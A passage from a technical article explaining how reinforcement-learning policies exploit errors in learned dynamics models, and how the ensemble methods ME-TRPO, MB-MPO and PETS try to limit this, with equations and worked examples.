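# Ensembles of Learned Dynamics Models as a Guard Against Policy Exploitation

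## How a policy comes to exploit errors in its own learned simulator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In the model-based form, the program first learns from recorded experience to predict what its actions will do, then works out how to act by practising on those predictions. This practice needs only computation, so it avoids the time and wear of trials on a physical robot. But the predictions are wrong in places, and a procedure that searches hard for reward tends to end up where the errors raise the predicted reward.

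In 2018, researchers tried to contain this problem with three methods that train several predictive neural networks instead of one. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) introduced ME-TRPO, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues, 2018) introduced MB-MPO. Both methods train a policy on the networks' predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which uses the networks for planning.

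### Learning a simulator and practising in it

In Swimmer, a standard test task, a simulated snake-like body has to push itself forward through a fluid. The state $s_t$ is a list of numbers giving the body's joint angles, joint velocities and centre-of-mass position at time step $t$. The action $a_t$ is the set of torques at the joints. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and in ME-TRPO it is a small neural network. In the version of the task that Kurutach and colleagues use, the reward at each step is the forward velocity minus a small penalty for effort, $0.005\|a_t\|^2$. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run of 200 steps, and the aim is to find a policy with a high expected return.

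The agent does not know the transition function $f$, which turns a state and an action into the next state. It therefore fits a dynamics model $\hat f_\phi$, a network that takes $s_t$ and $a_t$ and predicts $s_{t+1}$. (In practice the network outputs the change in state, and the program adds that to $s_t$. This spares the network from having to reproduce its own input.) Fitting means choosing the weights $\phi$ that minimise the one-step prediction loss over the dataset $D$ of recorded transitions:

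$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\in D}\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat f_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right\|^2$$

The network's prediction error is the average squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one. To simulate a longer stretch of behaviour, the program feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called an imagined rollout, and an error at one step carries over into all the later ones.

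The basic method is a loop. The agent runs its current policy in the environment and adds the resulting transitions to $D$. It refits the model on everything collected so far. Then it improves the policy on imagined rollouts from the model until the imagined return stops rising, and returns to the environment with the new policy. The policy is trained mostly on imagined data. In the MB-MPO experiments, each round collected 4,000 real transitions, while the policy optimisation used 100,000 imagined ones.

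An agent can also use a learned model without training a policy. It searches for a good sequence of actions from its current state, scoring each candidate by the return the model predicts. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and searches again. PETS uses this method, which is called model predictive control. Replanning gives some protection against model errors because each search starts from a true state rather than a predicted one. But the agent still picks the sequence with the highest predicted return, so it can choose one whose return the model overestimates.

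All three papers test their methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, so the "real environment" that the agent learns to simulate is itself a program. This makes exploitation easier to study, because experimenters can run any policy in the real environment as often as they like and compare its actual return with the return predicted by the learned model. The tasks range from cart-pole swing-up, where a cart must swing a hanging pole upright (four state variables and one action variable), to half-cheetah, a two-legged runner (17 state variables and six action variables). The runners' dynamics change abruptly when their feet strike the ground, while a swinging pole's dynamics have no such changes.

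### Why checking the model on held-out data is not enough

Model exploitation happens when a policy or planner scores well in the learned model by relying on the model's errors, and then scores badly in the real environment. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models with preference data, calls it the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. Older work mostly used the term "model bias". According to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), "model exploitation" became established only after 2018.

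Policy optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when they average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have a true return of 10, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The candidate that looks best will have an estimated return of about 13.2. The excess over 10 is entirely error, and it grows with the number of candidates. The problem is worse with a learned dynamics model because its errors are small where data are dense but can be very large where there are none, and nothing stops the optimiser from choosing policies that reach those regions.

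Early stopping guards against ordinary overfitting, where a network fits accidents of its training data, but it does not ensure that the model is accurate in the states a changing policy will visit. Kurutach and colleagues held back a third of their data for validation and stopped training the model when the error on that third no longer fell. A low validation error is good evidence that the model predicts well in states like those in the dataset. But the held-out transitions come from the same past policies as the training transitions, so the validation error does not measure accuracy in the other states the agent visits once optimisation changes the policy. Kurutach and colleagues note that supervised learning can ensure generalisation to new samples from the same distribution, while policy optimisation steers towards regions where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate.

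They also considered checking the policy instead of the model, by evaluating it from starting states not used in its training. This helps somewhat, but they say it isn't enough, because the same model still scores the policy and its errors are consistent from one starting state to the next.

There is a further mismatch, even in familiar states. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that model fitting minimises prediction error while the agent maximises reward, and that these objectives need not agree. The loss above gives an error in a joint angle that hardly affects progress the same weight as an equally large error in the velocity being rewarded.

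When a policy moves into a region where the model is wrong, the next round of real experience comes from that region, and refitting the model on it corrects the error. But this correction comes only after the policy has failed, and the next round of optimisation can exploit a different error.

Kurutach and colleagues show the failure in Swimmer. They ran their own method with a single dynamics model in place of the ensemble, and tracked both the return the model predicted for the policy and the return the policy earned in MuJoCo. By the end of policy optimisation in each round, the predicted return had risen while the real return was falling. Clavera and colleagues count Swimmer among the easier tasks, so the effect does not require a complicated body. Because the run covers only one task, it does not show how common or harmful exploitation is elsewhere.

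Exploitation of model errors is not always noticeable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that improves its actions by gradient steps inside a learned model. The paper makes the same comparison of predicted with actual return on the Acrobot Swingup task, over three random seeds and ten test episodes per seed, and finds only small differences. It tentatively attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which fits the idea that errors need many predicted steps to accumulate.

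### A formal definition, and what it leaves open

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the notion a precise form. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true transitions $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for its expected return under the learned ones. The pair $T, \hat T$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

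This means that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable. If the set of available policies contains an open set, so that a policy can be varied slightly in every direction, a model avoids the error only if it ranks all policies exactly by their real performance or rates them all equal.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the definition counts inversions of any size, including harmless reversals between policies that differ by a thousandth of a point. The paper also gives a condition that rules out inversions larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is sufficient that $1/(1-\gamma) < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and $\delta$ is the largest distance between the true and the learned next-state probabilities.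 The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, so looking ten times further ahead raises the size of inversion that the bound permits a hundredfold.

The numbers do not transfer to MuJoCo. The theorem covers finite sets of states, and for a deterministic network predicting continuous quantities, $\delta$ is 1, its maximum, whenever a prediction is even slightly wrong. But it seems that in MuJoCo, too, no method will remove every inversion, though a method might make the inversions smaller or keep the optimiser away from the large ones.

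All three 2018 methods take the reward function as given and learn only the transitions, so such errors can come only from the learned transitions. This separates model exploitation from reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward itself. When a swimmer exploits its model, the reward function correctly scores the velocity that the model predicts, but the swimmer would never reach that velocity in the actual environment.

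### Several networks that disagree

In this literature, an ensemble is a set of dynamics models of the same design, trained on the same data or on random resamplings of it. The models differ only because their initial weights, the order of their training data, and any resampling are random. Disagreement is the spread of their predictions for the same state and action.

Chua and colleagues use a simple example to illustrate why disagreement might be informative. They took 2,000 points from a sine wave, but only for inputs between $-2\pi$ and $-\pi$ and between $\pi$ and $2\pi$, which leaves a gap in the middle. They added random noise to the outputs, more in some places than in others. Then they fitted two probabilistic networks, which output a mean and a variance instead of a single prediction. The two networks' predictions agree near the data but tend to disagree away from it, where there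 are no points to constrain them.

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The scatter of the points around the sine wave is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the process that generates the data, so collecting more points would not reduce it. Each network's variance output is meant to capture this scatter. Ignorance about the curve inside the gap is epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred points in the gap would remove most of it. Disagreement between the networks is meant to track epistemic uncertainty, which matters more for exploitation because a policy exploits errors where the data are missing.

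An ensemble is meant to make such errors less rewarding to exploit. If an imagined success depends on one member's error, the other members will probably not reproduce it, so a policy that has to do well under all of them gains little by exploiting it. But the members share an architecture, a training procedure and most of their data, and nothing in their construction prevents them from being wrong in the same direction.

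### Why earlier answers had not scaled

The idea of guarding against model error by considering many possible models predates 2018. Its best-known form is PILCO, which *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes in full. PILCO models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that could have produced the data, which is narrow near the observations and wide away from them. It scores a policy by its expected cost over that whole distribution. PILCO learned to swing up a physical cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. In simulation, Deisenroth and colleagues also ran a version that used only the average function and ignored model uncertainty. Learning succeeded 94.52% of the time with the uncertainty and 0% without it.

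According to the paper, long predictions made without the uncertainty became essentially arbitrary and never came near the target, so the policy received no useful gradient. People sometimes take this result as proof that ignoring uncertainty invites exploitation, but exploitation would require the policy to find behavior that the model wrongly predicted to be good, and this policy found nothing that looked good even in the model.

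Computation time limited PILCO. Predicting a single step takes time proportional to $n^2E^2D$, with $n$ data points, $E$ predicted quantities and $D$ inputs. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse approximation after 300 data points, whereas a single round of ME-TRPO collects 3,000 time steps. Chua and colleagues compared PETS with a Gaussian-process method of the same family as PILCO, which did slightly better on cart-pole but was infeasible to run on the larger tasks. The usual Gaussian processes also assume smooth dynamics, which suits a pendulum better than a foot hitting the floor.

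Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over a network's weights, were the obvious replacement. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen approximated such a distribution with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and reached a final cost 25% below PILCO's on cart-pole swing-up, the only task for which they reported results. In *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016) went further in separating uncertainty about the weights from randomness in the environment, and improved on a plain network in a gas-turbine problem and two other benchmarks. They used fixed batches of data. Kurutach and colleagues objected that this limits the method to problems where data collected in advance by random exploration already cover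 what the policy will need.

An ensemble is simple by comparison. It consists of the same kind of network trained five times, with all five kept. Whether that is enough depends on three questions. The first is how disagreement among the networks restrains an optimiser that receives only imagined rewards. The second is whether the disagreement measures gaps in what the models have learned, or whether using several networks merely adds noise to the rollouts, which could help for unrelated reasons. The third is how much of the improvement reported in 2018 came from having several models, since the same papers also changed the policy optimiser, the form of the predictions or the way of planning.

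## Training a policy against an ensemble: ME-TRPO and MB-MPO

In both ME-TRPO and MB-MPO, the policy learns only from imagined states and rewards, with no measure of how much the dynamics models disagree. Disagreement can therefore restrain the policy only by changing the imagined rollouts. ME-TRPO mixes the ensemble members within each rollout, while MB-MPO uses one member per rollout and trains the policy to adapt to each member.

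### Switching members inside a rollout

Each round of ME-TRPO starts with 3,000 steps in the real environment, or 6,000 for Humanoid, a simulated human figure. To vary the policy during these steps, the program draws a new level of randomness for the actions in every rollout and adds some noise to the policy's weights. Kurutach and colleagues then fit $K$ dynamics models to the data collected so far. Each model is a deterministic network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which means it predicts a single next state rather than a distribution.

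ME-TRPO trains every ensemble member on the same data, without resampling, so training differs only in the initial weights and the order of the mini-batches, the small groups of transitions used in each training step. This is usually enough to produce different models. Weiner and Geise (2024), who adapted ME-TRPO to the control of fluid flows in *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations*, point out that fitting a network is a nonlinear problem, so different initial weights will probably lead to different final weights even on identical data.

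An imagined rollout starts from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, the program draws one of the $K$ members with equal probability, and that member predicts the next state. At the next step the program draws again. Suppose that $K=5$ and that member 3 wrongly predicts a large leap forward when the half-cheetah kicks in a certain way. A policy that tries the kick gets the leap a fifth of the time and something more ordinary otherwise. If the trick needs ten predictions in a row from member 3, it will work about once in ten million attempts. Switching therefore dilutes errors that pay off at once, and nearly eliminates those that one member has to sustain over many steps. (Researchers disagree about whether the switching expresses real uncertainty or only adds noise.)

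### Small policy updates that ignore the model's slopes

A neural network is differentiable, so the obvious way to improve the policy is backpropagation through time, which differentiates the imagined return with respect to the policy's weights by working backwards through every predicted step. This derivative contains a product with one factor per step, so it can explode or vanish. Over 200 steps, factors of about 1.1 multiply to roughly 190 million, and factors of 0.9 to less than a billionth. Clipping large gradients usually handles explosion but doesn't help with vanishing. Kurutach and colleagues also object that backpropagation relies on the model's slopes, while training fits only its predictions, so a model can pass close to every recorded state and still have the wrong slope there.

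ME-TRPO uses the ensemble purely as a simulator instead. The policy's actions are partly random, and the program raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\, R_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. The formula contains no derivative of the dynamics model.

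The gradient gives a direction but not a distance. For the distance, ME-TRPO relies on TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, developed for learning without a model. TRPO estimates how well a new policy would do from rollouts of the old one, by reweighting each action according to how much more or less often the new policy would take it:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]\le\delta$$

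$Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the old policy. This estimate does not account for a new policy visiting different states, so it is reliable only while the two policies are similar. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The constraint keeps its average over the visited states below $\delta$. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the trust region.

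The constraint is based on a theorem by Schulman and colleagues, which shows that an update cannot lower the return if it maximises a similar estimate minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which is the most that any single action can change the expected return. A penalty this large would allow only tiny steps, so they replaced it with a limit on the average divergence and gave up the strict guarantee.

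ME-TRPO sets $\delta$ to 0.01 and uses 50,000 imagined steps per update. For a policy with one action variable and a fixed amount of randomness, that limit lets the mean action shift by about 0.14 standard deviations. Each update therefore keeps the policy close to its predecessor, but a hundred updates can still carry it away from the data and into states where the models are wrong. TRPO only improves the return in the imagined environment, so a separate criterion has to end the round.

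### Ending the round by a vote

Write $J_k(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy when member $k$ alone predicts every step. After every five updates, ME-TRPO computes the fraction of members in which the policy has improved:

$$v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[J_k(\theta_{\text{new}})>J_k(\theta_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The bracketed term counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Policy optimisation continues while $v$ is at least 0.7. Suppose that $K=5$ and that the members give these imagined returns, with each check comparing a column with the one before it:

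| Member | At the start | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 112 | 118 |
| 2 | 104 | 109 | 107 |
| 3 | 98 | 103 | 101 |
| 4 | 101 | 140 | 190 |
| 5 | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| Average | 100 | 111.2 | 121.2 |

At the first check, the return has risen in four of the five members, so $v=0.8$ and training continues. At the second, it has risen only in members 1 and 4, so $v=0.4$ and the check fails, although the average return is ten points higher. All of that net gain comes from member 4, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting an error in that member. Because the vote does not depend on the size of each gain, one over-optimistic member cannot keep training going.

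With five members, the 70% threshold is effectively 80%, since three out of five is too few. Kurutach and colleagues tolerate failed checks for 25 updates, in case the policy recovers, before ending the round and collecting more data from the real environment.

The vote is a fairly rough safeguard. The policy has trained on the same members that evaluate it, so the vote does not test it on unseen models. If further updates made no real difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, at least four of five members would still show an improvement 19% of the time. If all the members share an error, the policy can exploit it and pass unanimously.

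The 70% threshold is not essential. Weiner and Geise used a similar count to decide when to return to a computationally demanding fluid simulator, which served as the real environment. Their controller rotates a cylinder in a channel to reduce the forces on it. When they required improvement in three of five members, a quarter of the training episodes ran in the simulator. Requiring only two of five reduced this to 15% with no loss of performance. Requiring three of ten reduced it to 6%, but training became much less stable and did not reach the best control. This last result is not directly comparable with the others, because they divided the data among the members, so each member of the larger ensemble had less to learn from.

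Hirlaender and Bruchon (2020), in *Model-free and Bayesian Ensembling Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Particle Accelerator Control*, ran a version of ME-TRPO on the real FERMI free-electron laser in Trieste. The policy adjusted two mirrors to maximise the laser's intensity, and they checked it on each ensemble member separately before trying it on the machine. After 450 real data points, the policy reached the target intensity in all 50 test episodes, in four or five steps on average. A single network with the same settings had not converged after 500 data points, though this was only one run. In their set-up, the next mirror position is the old position plus the action, and the networks also had to learn the reward, so most of the error the models could make was in the predicted intensity. In the 2018 papers, the reward function is known.

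Another option is to keep changing the models while the policy trains. Zhang, Clavera and colleagues (2019), in *Asynchronous Methods for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, alternated short bouts of model fitting and policy optimisation, so that the policy never trained against one fixed set of errors for long. On half-cheetah and Walker2d (a two-legged walker), this version of ME-TRPO learned from less real data than the usual one, averaged over four random seeds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy overfitting less to the models' flaws. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared real returns and didn't track the gap between imagined and real performance.

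### MB-MPO: every member is a separate task

MB-MPO also uses deterministic networks, but it trains each of its five on a different random subset of the data. The larger change is that it trains the policy by meta-learning, where a program practises on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed searching for initial weights from which one or a few gradient steps give good performance on any task in the set. Earlier work of this kind usually varied the reward between tasks, but MB-MPO keeps the reward fixed and varies the dynamics, with one task for each ensemble member. Clavera and colleagues describe each task as a different belief about how the real environment might behave.

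The meta-objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_k(\theta'_k)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta'_k=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta)$$

The equation on the right is the inner step. The program runs the current policy in member $k$, using that member for the whole rollout, and estimates which change in the policy's weights would raise the return there. It then takes one ordinary policy-gradient step of size $\alpha=0.001$ to get an adapted policy $\theta'_k$. Doing this for each of the five members, starting from the same $\theta$ each time, gives five adapted policies.

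The outer step changes $\theta$ itself. The program runs each adapted policy in its own member, measures the returns, and moves $\theta$ so that the average return *after* adaptation goes up. The adapted policies need new rollouts because, as Finn and colleagues explain, a policy gradient is valid only for data from the policy it is meant to improve. In MB-MPO these rollouts are imaginary, so they cost computation but no real experience. The outer step uses TRPO with the same KL limit as ME-TRPO, 0.01. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign in this update, but the objective is a return to be maximised, so the step should go uphill.)

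Since $\theta'_k$ depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient has to pass through the inner one:

$$\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta'_k)=\left(I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta J_k(\theta)\right)\nabla J_k(\theta'_k)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The second derivatives in the bracket describe how the inner step changes with $\theta$. They make the trust-region calculation compute-intensive, and Clavera and colleagues approximate part of it numerically.

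As a toy example, suppose the policy has one weight, $\theta$, and the ensemble has two members, with returns $J_1(\theta)=-(\theta-1)^2$ and $J_2(\theta)=-(\theta+1)^2$. The best policy is $\theta=1$ in the first member and $\theta=-1$ in the second. The best compromise is $\theta=0$, with a return of $-1$ in both. With a step size of 0.25, much larger than the one used in MB-MPO, one inner step from $\theta=0$ leads to $0.5$ in the first member and $-0.5$ in the second, which raises both returns to $-0.25$. Training therefore doesn't have to determine which member is right, as long as it finds a policy that one step can improve in either member.

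MB-MPO takes a fixed number of outer steps, normally 30, and then collects new data, without a vote among the ensemble members. This is simpler, but the number of steps doesn't depend on whether the policy is still improving under the members.

### Collecting data where each model is wrong

MB-MPO also uses the adapted policies to gather real data in every round after the first, which uses a random controller. It runs them in the real environment and adds their transitions to the dataset. Because one gradient step inside member $k$ raises the return that member $k$ predicts, each adapted policy tends to exploit the errors of its own model. Running it in the real environment therefore produces data from the places where that model is wrong.

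This is the usual correction loop of model-based learning, but with one exploiting policy per model instead of one overall. Clavera and colleagues argue that ME-TRPO cannot get this benefit, because a policy that works across all the members won't exploit the errors of any one. ME-TRPO gets its variety from random noise. Kurutach and colleagues mention sending the policy where the models disagree, but only as a question for future work.

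Clavera and colleagues tested the idea by collecting data with the unadapted policy instead. Collecting it with the adapted policies gave 12% better performance on half-cheetah and 11% better on the walker. The improvement is modest and doesn't establish the mechanism, because the test measured returns, not the models' errors on the two kinds of data. Five slightly different policies would produce more varied data than one policy even if none of them exploited its model. The inner step is also very small, so each adapted policy may have little room to exploit its model.

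### The 2D-point experiment

Clavera and colleagues expected the policy to become most adaptable where the models are least certain. To test this, they built an environment simple enough to plot in two dimensions. A point starts anywhere in the square $[-2, 2]^2$ and has to reach the centre. At each of 30 steps, it can move by up to 0.1 along each axis. The next state is the old position plus the action, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the centre.

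All successful rollouts end near the centre, so data accumulate there and the models are most accurate there. After 50 rounds, Clavera and colleagues mapped the standard deviation of the members' predictions at each position in the square. They also mapped the average KL divergence between the original policy and its adapted versions, which measures how much the inner step changes the policy's behaviour. Both quantities are low in the middle and higher towards the edges. They report a strong positive correlation between the two, and say that it held throughout training and under different settings.

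The result fits their account, in which the shared policy learns whatever the members agree on and the inner step handles the rest. But both quantities rise with distance from the centre, possibly for separate reasons. The policy's randomness is the same in every state, so the divergence depends mostly on how far the mean action moves. Because the network takes position as its input, a small change in the weights can easily move the output more at $(2,2)$ than near $(0,0)$, even if all the models agree. A test with plenty of data at the edges and a gap in the middle would have separated the two explanations.

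### One policy for every model, or one that adapts

ME-TRPO trains a single policy that has to work whichever ensemble member makes the next prediction, while MB-MPO trains a policy that may do less well in each member at first, as long as one gradient step corrects it. Clavera and colleagues classify ME-TRPO as a method that learns one robust policy, and say that MB-MPO's policy is robust where the models' predictions agree and adaptive where they differ. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of MB-MPO on a physical PR2 robot, which learned to stack Lego blocks and fit a shape into its hole within ten minutes per task.

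Clavera and colleagues describe ME-TRPO as an edge case of MB-MPO without adaptation. With $\alpha=0$, MB-MPO maximises the average of the members' returns, but the two methods still aren't quite the same, because MB-MPO uses the same member throughout each rollout, whereas ME-TRPO switches members at every step. Kurutach and colleagues tried both ways of sampling and preferred switching.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) makes a theoretical case for adaptation. It shows that when a fixed dataset leaves parts of the environment unknown, the Bayes-optimal policy depends on every transition the agent has seen since it began acting, not just on the current state. MB-MPO is only partly adaptive in this sense, because its policy chooses actions from the current state alone and the adaptation takes place in imagined rollouts. The algorithm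 outputs the unadapted weights $\theta$, and Clavera and colleagues use the unadapted policy for the returns they report. They suggest that this policy would be quick to fine-tune in the real environment, but it does not adjust itself as it runs. In the reported results, adaptation is used to train the policy and collect data.

Neither method subtracts a penalty from the reward where the members disagree. If anything, MB-MPO's objective slightly favours one kind of disagreement. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of $J_k(\theta)$ and $\bar g$ the average of these gradients. For small $\alpha$,

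$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta'_k)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta)+\alpha\|\bar g\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_k\|g_k-\bar g\|^2$$

The last term is the spread of the members' gradients, meaning how much they differ in the direction they would move the policy. Its sign is positive, so the objective rewards this spread. That makes sense for a method that relies on adapting later, but a cautious method would penalize the spread.

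Both methods maximise an average return, which can favour a policy that exploits one member's error. Suppose one policy gets a return of 20 in all five members, while another gets 10 in four of them and 100 in the fifth. The second has the higher average, 28, even if the 100 comes entirely from model error. ME-TRPO has some protection because it switches members during a rollout, which would probably disrupt the sequence of predictions that produces the 100. A direct move from the first policy to the second would also fail ME-TRPO's vote, because it would improve the return in only one of the five members. MB-MPO keeps each member for a whole rollout and has no vote, so it depends more on the next batch of real data to expose the error.

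An algorithm can also build caution into the objective without an explicit penalty. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on many versions of a physics simulator that differ in properties such as body mass and ground friction. It runs the policy in a sample of these versions, keeps only the worst rollouts (the bottom 10% in the main tests), and updates the policy on them. In the example above, a rule that scored policies only on the worst fifth of the members would choose the policy that earns 20 everywhere. Clavera and colleagues argue that such robust policies tend to be over-conservative. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw no significant loss of performance in their experiments, but every version of their simulator obeyed sensible physics. A learned network can be wildly wrong, so training only on the worst cases could let one badly fitted member dominate.

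On the FERMI laser, Hirlaender and Bruchon tried a pessimistic version that always used the ensemble member with the lowest predicted reward. The policy improved steadily but too slowly to be practical on the machine, and drawing members at random worked best in their ME-TRPO runs. Pessimism does the most harm when real trials are available, because a policy that avoids whatever is uncertain never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty.

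## Planning with an ensemble: PETS

PETS trains no policy and uses its learned models only for planning. The name stands for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". The ensemble is a set of five probabilistic networks, and trajectory sampling is how PETS simulates a plan with them. The agent collects data and refits its models in the usual loop, running one trial per round and using a random controller for the first.

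### Plan, act once, plan again

Model predictive control chooses the actions that maximise the expected reward over the next $T$ steps:

$$\arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\ \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_\tau,a_\tau)\big]$$

$T$ is the planning horizon, and the planner ignores rewards beyond it. The agent executes only $a_t$, then plans again from the state it reaches. Each search therefore starts from the actual state, but replanning doesn't correct errors in the models. PETS does not retrain its networks until the trial ends, so if their predictions overestimate the reward from some movement, the next search can repeat the error.

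Chua and colleagues chose planning partly because it is simple and needs no gradients. They also tried to train a policy by backpropagating through their models, but this did not work, possibly because the gradients were chaotic.

The simplest search is random shooting, which generates many random action sequences and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), which PETS builds on, used this search with a single deterministic network. Random shooting scales badly as plans include more numbers. A plan for the half-cheetah has six torques per step, so a 30-step plan has 180 numbers, and random guesses rarely get many of them right at once.

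PETS uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) instead. The program keeps a normal distribution for each of the 180 numbers, samples 500 sequences, scores them in the model, and picks out the best few, called the elites. It then refits the distribution to the elite set $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mu\leftarrow\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{E}}a,\qquad \sigma^2\leftarrow\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{E}}(a-\mu)^2$$

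After five rounds, the samples concentrate around plans that scored well. CEM remains a standard planner for learned models. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) notes that CEM treats the model as a black box. Like ME-TRPO, it uses the model's predictions but not its gradients.

Chua and colleagues compared the two searches on half-cheetah, using the MuJoCo simulator itself as the model to remove model error. Each search could try 2,500 sequences per step, and CEM did significantly better. When Pineda, Amos and colleagues (2021), in *MBRL-Lib*, ran a CEM planner directly on the half-cheetah simulator, it collected a reward of about 20,000 and then crashed the simulator with a numerical overflow after 679 steps. Since CEM can break even the real simulator, it should easily find the weak points of a learned model.

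Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) found, in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, that some details of the search appear only in the PETS source code. The code starts each search from the previous step's plan, shifted forward by one step. It blends each new mean with the old one, because estimates of so many parameters from a small elite set are noisy. It also limits samples to within two standard deviations of the mean and keeps the standard deviation small enough that every sample stays within the torque limits.

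After the last round, PETS executes the first action of the mean plan rather than of the best plan it sampled. Pineda and colleagues say that averaging over the top plans often helps avoid overfitting to a model's idiosyncrasies. A plan that relies on a narrow model error needs precise actions to exploit it, and averaging the plan with others will usually change those actions too much. Pinneri and colleagues prefer the best sampled plan because the search never evaluates the mean plan. However, they ran their ablations on the true simulator, which has no model errors to exploit, so their preference may not carry over to a learned model.

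### Five networks that predict a mean and a variance

Each of the five ensemble members is a probabilistic network. Write $\mu_\phi$ for its mean and $\Sigma_\phi$ for the diagonal matrix of its variances, one for each component of the next state. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, which (up to constants) is

$$\sum_n\Big[\big(\mu_\phi(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma_\phi^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big(\mu_\phi(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big)+\log\det\Sigma_\phi(s_n,a_n)\Big]$$

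For a single predicted quantity with error $e$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$, each term reduces to $e^2/\sigma^2+\ln\sigma^2$. The first part grows when the squared error is large compared with the predicted variance, and the second keeps the network from reducing the loss by always predicting a huge variance. If the error is 0.1, a predicted variance of 0.01, which matches the squared error, gives a loss of about $-3.6$. A variance of 1 gives 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001 gives about 91, so the loss penalizes overconfidence far more than excessive caution.

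The predicted variance is meant to represent randomness in the environment, but the standard tasks have very little. The PETS code's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists action noise as an option that is off by default. In those tasks, the variance probably reflects what the network fails to fit, such as the jolt when a foot strikes the ground.

The variance means very little away from the data, because the loss contains terms only for recorded transitions and training therefore doesn't determine the variance elsewhere. Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode towards infinity in new states, which a planner tends to reach. A Gaussian process doesn't have this problem, because its variance is bounded and changes smoothly.

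Their remedy was to keep the variance within the range seen in training. The network outputs a log variance $\ell$, and the program passes it through two soft limits:

$$\ell\leftarrow\ell_{\max}-\mathrm{softplus}(\ell_{\max}-\ell),\qquad \ell\leftarrow\ell_{\min}+\mathrm{softplus}(\ell-\ell_{\min})$$

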